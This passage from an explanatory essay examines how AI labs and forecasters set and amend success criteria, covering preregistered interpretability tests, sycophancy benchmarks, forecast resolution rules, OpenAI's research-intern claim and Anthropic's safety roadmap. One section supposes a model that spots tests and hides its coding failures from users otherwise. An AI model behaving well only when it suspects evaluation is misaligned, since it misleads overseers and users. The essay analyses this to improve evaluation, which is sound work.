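The lab should also say what it will do next in each case. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, took this approach further than most. Xun trained a very small language model, with 25.7 million parameters, on puzzles about cause and effect. The model's internal activity contained information about the true causes, but on some puzzles the model did not use it and answered from misleading correlations instead. Xun wanted to know whether an intervention could make the model use that information.

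Before the experiment, Xun set three gates, each with a threshold and a decision about what to do if the gate failed. All three gates failed.

| Question | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hidden information linked to the model's behaviour? | A measurable link in at least 25 of 50 puzzles | 11 of 50 |
| Does the model represent different kinds of evidence in a similar way? | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
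| Can a detector trained on some puzzles read the information in new ones? | A score above a set floor | 0.37 at worst, where guessing scores 0.5 |

After a result of 11 out of 50, Xun switched from reading out the information to altering the model's internal activity, rather than calling the result a partial success or lowering the similarity threshold. This worked when Xun copied in activity from a run where the model had behaved correctly, which restored 89% of the desired change on average, against a registered minimum of 50%.

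A practical system would have no correct run to copy from, so Xun built one that had to detect when the model needed help and work out the change itself. The system failed three of its five registered criteria. One required a measure of the model's pull towards the misleading answer to fall to 0.08, but it stayed at 0.38. Xun then published the conclusion written for this outcome, that success "is not achieved at this resolution with this method."

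Xun next registered an amendment before collecting any new data, then removed the detector and applied the change every time. The pull fell only to 0.26, so Xun cancelled a larger follow-up experiment, as the amendment required.

Prewritten conclusions determine whether an experiment counts as a success, but they don't explain the result, as Xun's study shows. Xun first recorded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it. The logs then showed that the detector had not fired in any of the 2,400 responses to the puzzles where the model needed help, so the intervention had never happened on those puzzles. Xun published this correction too.

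A researcher can also claim too much in a conclusion written in advance. Xun's last prewritten conclusion is that the whole family of such interventions is inadequate at that point in the model, but the experiment tried only two strengths. Prewritten conclusions are safest when they cover only what the experiment will vary.

This is one author's study of one tiny model, and its findings may not apply to large ones, but it is an unusually complete example of procedure. Xun hashed each set of criteria before collecting the data, but recorded the hashes in the study's own log. An outside registry would have made the dates easier to trust.

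### A fixed threshold on a poor measure

None of this helps unless the measure captures the behaviour the claim is about. If Gringras had not noticed that the sycophancy items were about computer science, the study would have had a registered outcome and margin, but its precise result would have been about something other than sycophancy.

Even good questions can produce different results depending on their format. Gringras gave five models the same 220 items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of the multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 did best in the first format and Opus 4.6 in the second. Switching to open-ended questions raised the score by more than 14 points for four of the five models, so a lab that made this switch between its before and after tests could clear a 5-point threshold without any training.

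Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the others, so some of the gap may be due to the scoring. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the blog post reported a difference of 16 points on the bias test and the October paper reported 5. A researcher should also register the format, and preferably test both formats.

The large fall under map-reduce was partly a problem of measurement too. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it nearly always dropped the answer options, so the model had to answer without seeing them. Gringras restored the options in a smaller test on 200 questions. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in measured safety in four models, but none of it in Llama 4.

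Researchers can check for such problems by registering a control that the method should not affect, a second measure of the same behaviour, and the number of transcripts that a person will read before anyone calculates the results. Reading the transcripts is the most important of these checks. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks on the factual questions. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter and had counted the "I" in sentences like "I can determine that..." as the answer. Correcting this cut the gap to 15 points. Rerunning the analysis in hundreds of ways had not exposed the bug, and Gringras found it by reading the responses.

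The hardest problem for alignment research is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. Gringras cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for evidence that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass any threshold.

Suppose the lab's original model recognises 20% of the coding tasks as tests and is always honest on those. On the rest it hides its failures 37.5% of the time, so the overall rate is 30%. Now suppose the new training has no effect on the model's honesty but makes it better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 41% of them. The measured rate falls to 22%. With 4,000 trials per arm, the lab would declare success under its plan, even though the training had not made the model more honest with its users.

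The lab can reduce this risk by drawing its tasks from real coding sessions. It can also count how often each model mentions being tested, and report the results with and without those trials. It shouldn't rely only on the results that exclude them, because if the training changes how often the model voices suspicion, the remaining trials in the two arms are no longer comparable. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Until researchers can reliably detect that, the conclusion the lab registers for a successful result should cover only how the model behaves on these tasks, not how it will behave in real use.

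## Resolution criteria for a capability forecast

Unlike a lab that chooses and takes its own measurements, a forecaster has to describe something that other people will build, test and announce, perhaps years later. Forecasters check their wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what was meant.

The question "Will AI pass Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2026?" fails the clairvoyant test. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, released in January 2025. Even a clairvoyant who knew every score that every model will ever get on it would have to ask what counts as a pass, whether the model may search the web, and whose measurement to use.

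### The parts of a resolution rule

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing AI forecasters, resolves each question using only an event, a source and a date. These are enough when nothing unexpected happens. The other parts of a resolution rule cover cases where a leaderboard closes, a test changes or two people interpret the same result differently.

Suppose a forecaster had rewritten the question about the exam in June 2025:

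| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI model, available to the paying public, answers every question in the exam as archived on 1 June 2025 |
| Conditions | One attempt per question, with no web search, code or other tools |
| Threshold | At least 70.0% correct, before rounding |
| Source | The public leaderboard kept by the exam's makers |
| Deadline and time zone | The score appears there by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026 |
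| Fallback | If the leaderboard closes or drops that version, a named evaluator runs the archived questions on the five leading models released before the deadline |
| Who decides | A named person with no stake in the answer, with one appeal to a second |
| Void | Only if nobody can run the archived questions; otherwise, no qualifying score means "no" |

A forecaster has to specify the deadline's time zone, because when a company releases a model at 6 p.m. on 31 December in San Francisco, it is already January in London. *CruxBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models find information relevant to forecasts, counts only events between midnight UTC at the start of the first day and 23:59:59 UTC on the last. A forecaster also has to say whether the deadline applies to running the test or publishing the score, since labs may publish scores weeks after measuring them.

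*CruxBench* has an AI model resolve its questions from news articles, and tells it to declare a question unresolvable if the data are missing, the evidence is indirect or the reports conflict. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, which can discard doubtful questions and use the rest, but it would be a bad rule for a single public forecast that AI will achieve something. Suppose the forecast is that a model will score 70% on a test, and nobody reports such a score. The most likely reason is that no model achieved it, so voiding the question would keep a forecast that was probably wrong from being counted as a miss.

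Criteria that include every part can still leave a loophole. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The checklist covers whether key terms are defined, whether each date has a year and a time zone, whether the source will be unambiguous, and whether anything could make the question resolve contrary to its spirit. For example, a company could satisfy every line of the table above by training a model on leaked answers. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so the forecaster should add a sentence on the question's purpose ("to find out whether models can answer expert questions they have not seen") and let whoever resolves the question use it when the other rules give no clear answer.

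### When the benchmark changes

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), which introduced the exam, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. By then the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68% on that version for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

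Someone who predicted only "70% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2026" could cite the first score as a hit, and a critic could cite the second as a miss. Comparing the two scores doesn't settle the argument, because they come from different models, questions and testers. Under the rule in the table, neither would count, because one was obtained with tools and the other on the refined questions.

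Revising a test can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model gives the true answer to 75% of the questions, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. The model will score about 67.5%. If the makers delete the faulty questions, it will score 75% and cross a 70% threshold. Removing questions that were too easy can instead lower the score.

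The safest response to a benchmark revision is to archive one version and stick to it, but testers tend to move to the new version and may never publish the score that the forecast depends on. The forecaster can pay someone to run the old version, which is usually affordable for a set of written questions. The forecaster can also write a conversion rule in advance. For example, the grader could run the same five models on both versions and shift the threshold by the average difference. If the models scored 4 points lower on the new version, a 70% threshold would become 66%. The conversion is rough, particularly if the revision affected some models more than others, but setting the rule in advance prevents anyone from choosing it after seeing who benefits.

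The resolution criteria should also specify which tools, if any, the model may use. "With tools" could mean a calculator or a web browser, and a model with a browser might find the exam's answers online. If the forecast is about what a model can answer from its training alone, it should resolve on the score without tools. If it is about what a customer can get done with the model, the criteria should allow tools. A forecaster who cares about both should write two questions.

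Saturation is harder to plan for. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, so a forecast of 95% can come true only if a model reproduces some of the key's mistakes. The forecaster should estimate the answer key's error rate before choosing a threshold near the maximum.

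Testers may also stop running a benchmark once it saturates, which can happen quickly. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74% in 22 months, so a forecast that runs to 2029 should probably name a successor test or not depend on a benchmark. The evaluation group METR has had similar trouble with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

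### OpenAI's automated research intern

Some forecasts are made without a benchmark. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He wrote that the company might "totally fail", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling the first goal "plausible". He was less careful in defining that goal, since the word "intern" doesn't specify which tasks the system must do. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal.

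The description of the intern had changed along the way:

| Date | Speaker | Description of the intern |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman | An automated AI research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
| October 2025 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | A system with "research intern" capabilities that significantly accelerates human research |
| March 2026 | Pachocki | A system that can take on tasks that would take a person a few days |
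| April 2026 | Pachocki | Differs from a full researcher in how long it works mostly autonomously, or in how specific its instructions must be |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported Pachocki's first description, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) reported the second. The April description comes from a podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026).

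Even the deadline was ambiguous. "By September 2026" could mean before the month began or before it ended, and OpenAI made its announcement during the month.

#### The company's case

Pachocki had used the phrase "a few days" six months earlier, so OpenAI did not invent it to fit its results. The qualifiers also suit the word "intern", since human interns work on defined tasks and have supervisors. In the April interview, Pachocki had already said that he expected a system in 2026 that could take a specific technical idea and carry it out, and had ruled out one that researchers could simply tell to solve alignment.

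OpenAI's researchers also seem to find the agents useful. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In July Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's next report, in November, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Working for the company that made the claim may bias them, but they also have to use the agents every day.

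#### The critics' case

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. It also points to three qualifiers: the tasks are well defined, a person directs the work, and the time horizon is days instead of months.

"Including" may be the weakest word in the definition, because a system that had completed one such task in a hundred would satisfy it. OpenAI did not specify what success rate an intern must reach or how much help it may have.

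The definition also dropped autonomy, which Pachocki had stressed in April. Three lengths of time are easy to confuse: how long a person would need for the task, how long the agent runs, and how long it runs before someone has to step in. If an agent took two hours to finish a task that would take a person three days, it would meet the September definition even if a researcher had to correct it every ten minutes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, confused the first two, describing tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours" when OpenAI meant tasks that would take a person that long.

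#### A few days, or a few hours

The most quoted figure in the September post was 3.1 workdays of agent runtime for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the runtime produces 3.1 times the science. An agent that spends all night on a dead end still adds to the runtime. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had more computing power.

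Success on assigned tasks is much closer to what the definition describes. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. The longest tasks discussed in the post's text would take a person four to eight hours, and over half of the successes on those needed at least one human intervention. Three working days is 24 hours, three to six times as long.

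OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. If agents succeeded on 40 tasks, failed on 30 and left 30 uncertain, the reported rate would be 57%, while the share of tasks known to have succeeded would be 40%. (Those numbers are invented.)

The company published better figures on 18 November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human intervention:

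| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, though OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

We can roughly estimate the success rate for a three-day (24-hour) task. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by as much as the step between the two October bands, agents would complete about 18% of such tasks unaided. If they instead fail at a constant hourly rate, at the level implied by the longer band, they would complete about 2%. Neither assumption is very reliable, particularly since researchers choose which tasks to delegate, but both suggest that agents still did not complete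 most multi-day tasks unaided in October.

That doesn't refute the September claim, which allows for human direction. With a researcher's help, agents probably finish some tasks that would take a person days. But the published figures don't show how many, or how much help the agents need. OpenAI met its own definition in a weak sense, but nobody can say whether it met its October 2025 goal, because that goal had no success criterion.

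### Criteria that OpenAI could have set in 2025

A workable rule would have fitted on one page. This one keeps the supervision that the word "intern" implies but limits it:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An OpenAI system completes research tasks that would take a skilled researcher 16 to 40 working hours |
| Tasks | 100, drawn at random by an outside evaluator from a list that researchers wrote before any agent tried them |
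| Length of task | Two researchers estimate it separately before the attempt |
| Help | A written brief, then at most one message of advice per eight hours of estimated human time; nobody else edits the work |
| Threshold | At least 50 of the 100 completed; uncertain outcomes count as failures |
| Judges | Two researchers from other teams, using acceptance conditions written with each task; the evaluator breaks ties |
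| Source | A report by METR, or by a named substitute if METR declines |
| Deadline | All attempts finished by 23:59 UTC on 30 September 2026, and the report published by 30 November |
| Void | Only if neither evaluator is willing to run the test |
| If OpenAI refuses access | The goal counts as unmet |

Drawing tasks at random addresses the caveat in the November report that if researchers delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to complete, the success rate partly measures their skill at delegating.

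The last line prevents OpenAI, which controls the evidence, from using secrecy to void the question and escape a result it dislikes. The line may seem harsh, because a company can have good reasons to keep outsiders away from its research. OpenAI could still say that it believed it had met the goal, but not that it had passed the test.

The threshold of 50 is a judgement, and someone else might prefer 30 or 80. A sample of 100 tasks is large enough to make the choice meaningful, because a system with a true success rate of 60% would pass about 98% of the time and one with a true rate of 40% about 3% of the time. A more literal test of "intern" would give the same tasks to human interns and require the system to do at least as well. This would also stop people arguing about whether 50% is good.

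### Criteria for March 2028

OpenAI can still set criteria for its second goal before knowing the result, and the goal as worded badly needs them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said in the October 2025 livestream that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means". Taken literally, this makes the definition part of what OpenAI plans to deliver by the deadline.

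The descriptions so far differ. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* describes many agents working on problems across mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. The September 2026 post describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, so a system could meet that description without meeting the other two.

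Usage statistics won't distinguish between them. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI says "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the ratings come partly from Claude. OpenAI's figures measure success on delegated tasks. Both measures could approach 100% while people still chose every research question.

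A better test would give the system a goal and see whether it can do the research:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | Given a one-page goal in deep learning or alignment, the system chooses its own experiments, runs them and writes up the result |
| Projects | 12, written by an outside panel, each likely to take a skilled researcher three to six months |
| Secrecy | The panel publishes a hash of the list by 30 June 2027 and gives OpenAI each project only when work on it starts |
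| Comparison | For each project, one skilled researcher works on the same goal with the same budget for experiments |
| Help | None on technical matters; people may grant permissions and stop unsafe actions |
| Threshold | On at least 6 of the 12, three reviewers who don't know which report is which rate the system's at least as highly, by majority |
| Deadline | All the system's reports submitted by 23:59 UTC on 31 March 2028, and the verdict published by 30 September 2028 |
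| Who decides | The outside panel, with its membership fixed by 30 June 2027 |
| Void | Only if the panel dissolves and nobody replaces it; if OpenAI withdraws, the goal counts as unmet |

The human side of this would take three to six researcher-years, which OpenAI could fund. Twelve projects are too few to measure the system's success rate well, since a score of 6 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. They would still show whether OpenAI had passed the test it agreed to. The reviewers might guess which report came from the machine, so they should record their guesses.

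A single test in 2027 or 2028 may not capture everything a researcher does. A company could publish other evidence alongside the result, as long as this test alone determines whether the company met the goal.

### What a disputed resolution does to a score

Forecasters often measure the accuracy of their probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the question resolves yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it resolves no.

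Suppose someone in October 2025 gave a 70% chance that OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026. The forecast scores 0.09 if the grader accepts OpenAI's definition, but probably 0.49 if the grader requires unaided success on most multi-day tasks.

The gap between the two scores is 2p − 1 for a forecast p above 50%, so disputes cost confident forecasters most.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no | Difference |
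|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

How a disputed question is resolved can also reverse the ranking of forecasters. Someone who said 90% scores better than someone who said 60% if the answer is yes, and much worse if it is no.

When a question is ambiguous, sensible forecasters adjust for the chance that the grader will read it differently. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an event will happen as they understand it, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the grader will read the question in the opposite way. Their best forecast is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A reader who sees 74% will assume that the forecaster doubts the technology, when most of the doubt is about the wording.

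*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a real prediction market on whether US forces would enter Iran. After an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter, most traders concluded that a rescue did not count, and the price of "yes" fell almost to zero. The market then resolved yes. At a price of 2%, the Brier score would have been 0.0004 under the traders' reading of the rule, but it was 0.96 under the official one. The paper points out that a standard statistical test of trading skill would class traders who bet "no" as unskilled, although they responded sensibly to public information about an ambiguous rule.

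AI questions can have the same problem. In 2020 Metaculus opened a question about when the first "weakly general" AI would be announced. One condition was that the system could pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, part of an annual chatbot contest. The contest lapsed after 2019, so forecasters have had to argue about whether a given model would have won a prize that was no longer awarded. A fallback clause could have specified another test or a procedure for running one.

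Platforms deal with ambiguity in different ways. The Iran market used the UMA Optimistic Oracle, in which someone proposes an answer and holders of a digital token vote if anyone disputes it. A vote always produces an answer, which traders need to get paid, but voters can choose a reading that few traders expected. Metaculus can instead resolve a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the question itself is faulty. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

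Leaving doubtful questions unscored is fairer to the forecaster, but it can distort a track record. Near misses are more likely to be disputed than clear failures, so a forecaster whose near misses are all voided will look better than one whose questions were precise enough to resolve. A published record should therefore include the number of void questions next to the average score.

Ambiguity in a resolution rule is easiest to fix before anyone makes a forecast. In the Metaculus checklist, an AI model rates a question's source from 0 to 100, where 100 means that no two informed, well-intentioned people would reasonably disagree about what the source shows. A forecaster can run a similar check by inventing five awkward outcomes, such as a score of 69.96% or a model withdrawn the day after its release, and asking two people to decide independently how the question would resolve in each case.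 If their answers differ, the rule needs another sentence to cover that case.

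## Changing or retiring a goal after it has been published

Even a carefully worded goal may need to change, because a company may find a cheaper way to the same end or learn that the goal was not worth its cost. An amendment is acceptable if the goal's owner dates it, explains it, makes it before knowing the result and shows the new wording beside the old. COMPare was more lenient about timing and accepted any change that trial researchers declared. An owner who wants to change a goal after the result is known should grade the old version first.

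Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, is a list of dated but non-binding safety goals. It is a good test of this rule because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the earlier wording of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully modified. Anthropic (2026) says that it may change the goals, but will try not to make them less ambitious just because it "simply can't execute". The four goals below all date from 19 February.

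| Goal | First target date | Changes | Final status, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | One deadline reworded on 10 July | Retired 19 October 2026 |
| Security "moonshots" | 1 April 2026 | Two specific projects added on 2 April; one date moved on 5 May | Completed 30 September 2026 |
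| Data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed 5 May 2026, with no successor |

### Four goals and their endings

#### Red-teaming

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the classifiers. The February goal was an internal method for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) that would match or exceed the "current collective abilities" of all the bounty participants. Anthropic would judge this in a report, based on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

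In October the company announced that it had built an automated system and compared it with bounties held between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

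Whether that meets the goal depends on what "collective abilities" means. If it means the best result anyone in the group can produce, the best submission represents the whole group, and the system passed. If it means everything the group found, the best submission leaves most of it out. Suppose the participants found ten weaknesses on one question, and the system found one more serious weakness that they missed. The system would win that pairing, but a company that relied on it alone would leave the other ten unfixed.

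Anthropic says it judges its findings more substantial "in aggregate", which supports the broader reading, but its published figures cover only the best submissions. It plans a longer post, where it could settle the matter by reporting how many distinct weaknesses each side found and how many both found.

The 24 pairings also amount to fewer than 24 independent tests, because they reuse eight questions. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, since the system came out ahead on all eight, and an evenly matched rival would do that about once in 256 attempts. More importantly, the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison used only the biological classifiers. Anthropic has good evidence that its system finds stronger attacks than the best bounty hunter does, but it has not yet shown that the system could replace all the bounty hunters.

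#### Claude's Constitution

In July, Anthropic amended one part of its goal concerning Claude's Constitution, a public document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the revised text.

This change, which Anthropic called a clarification, can allow a much longer delay. If the company revised the document on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. The new trigger is sensible, since a draft that has not yet been used to train a deployed model affects few people. But Anthropic gave no reason beyond clarity, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had already missed a deadline under the old wording.

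On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal without grading it. Its update gives enough detail for a reader to try to grade the goal.

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported | Met, by the original wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution current | Done | Apparently |
| Check a representative sample of training data against it | Done at first, then dropped as a routine | Partly |
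| Use interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) when assessing alignment | Featured in all recent system cards, the reports on new models | Apparently |
| "Thoroughly red-team" the arguments that Claude is aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended | Probably not |

The verdict in the last row follows from the text of the goal. In February Anthropic wrote that it had run several limited exercises of this kind and would need to do more for them to count as thorough. It then did less than it intended, so it could have recorded a miss, or a partial success on one of the partial-credit scales, before retiring the goal.

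Anthropic stopped the routine data check because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping it may have been a good use of staff time. But a check can find nothing because the data are sound or because the check is weak. Anthropic could find out which by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the check catches. The update doesn't mention such a test.

Retiring the goal left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, and Anthropic no longer has a public deadline for systematic alignment audits. It still expects to be running them by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, and it considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

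#### Security moonshots

At first, the security goal was only for Anthropic to choose one to three ambitious research projects and set targets for each by 1 April. Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had chosen two.

One Anthropic project was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical protection. The first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, saying it wanted to spend the resources on broader security improvements. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

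This amendment was good in form, since Anthropic made it ten days before the deadline, gave a specific reason and left the old date visible. But it also extended a 43-day task to 181 days. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company chose to work on something else or couldn't finish in time, so it is very hard for them to check Anthropic's promise not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out.

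In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments, which went beyond the first phase, but had not focused on physical security. It described testing the effect on productivity but did not say whether it had finished the analysis of costs and timelines.

The other project was to prototype "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that they can be traced to a particular set of model weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems and wrote that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves it unclear whether the goal was fully met. It also renamed the technique "inference verification", explaining that there are several ways to get high assurance. The April goal had asked for a way of signing outputs "reliably, provably", and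 the new name no longer implies proof. Both projects may well deserve credit, but the archive lists them under "Completed", and a reader who sees only that heading will miss the qualifications.

#### Data retention

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Its goal was to finish an internal report on the subject by 1 April, then within six weeks either publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one. It completed the report on 29 March. On 5 May it announced that it would not set a new goal, because it was already running a major project on data retention and did not think another public deadline would help.

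Anthropic met this goal on time under its detailed wording. The summary above those details said Anthropic would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the report, and it did not. The details should take precedence, since Anthropic published both together, but they made the goal very hard to fail. Only a late report or complete silence would have counted as failure. A current goal, due on 15 January 2027, is hard to fail for the same reason, because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or by explaining why it decided not to.

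### What the archive lets an outsider check

Anyone can use the archive to reconstruct what Anthropic promised, when it changed the wording, and how close the deadline was at the time. The company even logged the correction of a mistyped date in July. Medical researchers disclose at most about a fifth of the discrepancies between their registered and published outcomes, and OpenAI changed its description of its research intern over a year without logging the changes.

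The log shows when Anthropic announced a decision, but the company may have made it much earlier. If staff knew in August that the red-teaming of alignment arguments would fall short, readers couldn't tell from the archive. Most of the supporting evidence, including the data-retention report and the full bounty comparison, is internal. Anthropic has redacted parts of the public Roadmap and shares the complete version only with full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

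Anthropic also hosts the archive and decides which modifications are meaningful enough to include. Outsiders can protect themselves against later edits by saving dated copies elsewhere. They can also compare the archive with the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires these reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. If the next report does not list the Constitution goal as a failure, readers will know that Anthropic did not grade it as one.

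### Thresholds that trigger costly duties

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, rewrote most of the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the old and new thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has since revised the new threshold twice.

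| Version | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3.0, lower threshold | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | A written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
| Before 3.0, upper threshold | A model could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | Further safeguards, which Anthropic had left largely undefined |
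| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Completing several Roadmap goals and publishing Risk Reports with outside review |

The biggest change is that the entry-level threshold is gone. Anthropic no longer has to decide whether its models can do a junior researcher's job, or to write the safety case it would have needed if they could.

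The July definition of doubled progress is demanding. It requires as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. Because gains multiply, the normal annual gain has to be squared. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain. That pace must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

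In July Anthropic also settled a case that earlier wordings had left open. Suppose research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restore the old pace. AI would then have doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because the overall pace would be unchanged. It argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That reasoning is coherent, but the decision also makes a threshold with burdensome consequences harder to cross, in a year when Claude was taking on a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's own research.

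Anthropic dated these changes and explained them in a changelog. It described April's changes as "mostly clarificatory" but conceded that some were substantive. It is less clear that Anthropic made the changes before knowing the result. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds and that it was uncertain whether they had passed them. The company could remove much of the doubt by reporting for a year or so whether its models meet the old thresholds as well as the new ones.

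An earlier amendment came even closer in time to a result. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. The company explained that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model than to steal it, and that few employees would be capable of theft. This may be correct, but Anthropic should expect readers to be suspicious because it relaxed the standard in the month it had to meet it.

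#### The implied pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop development if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0.

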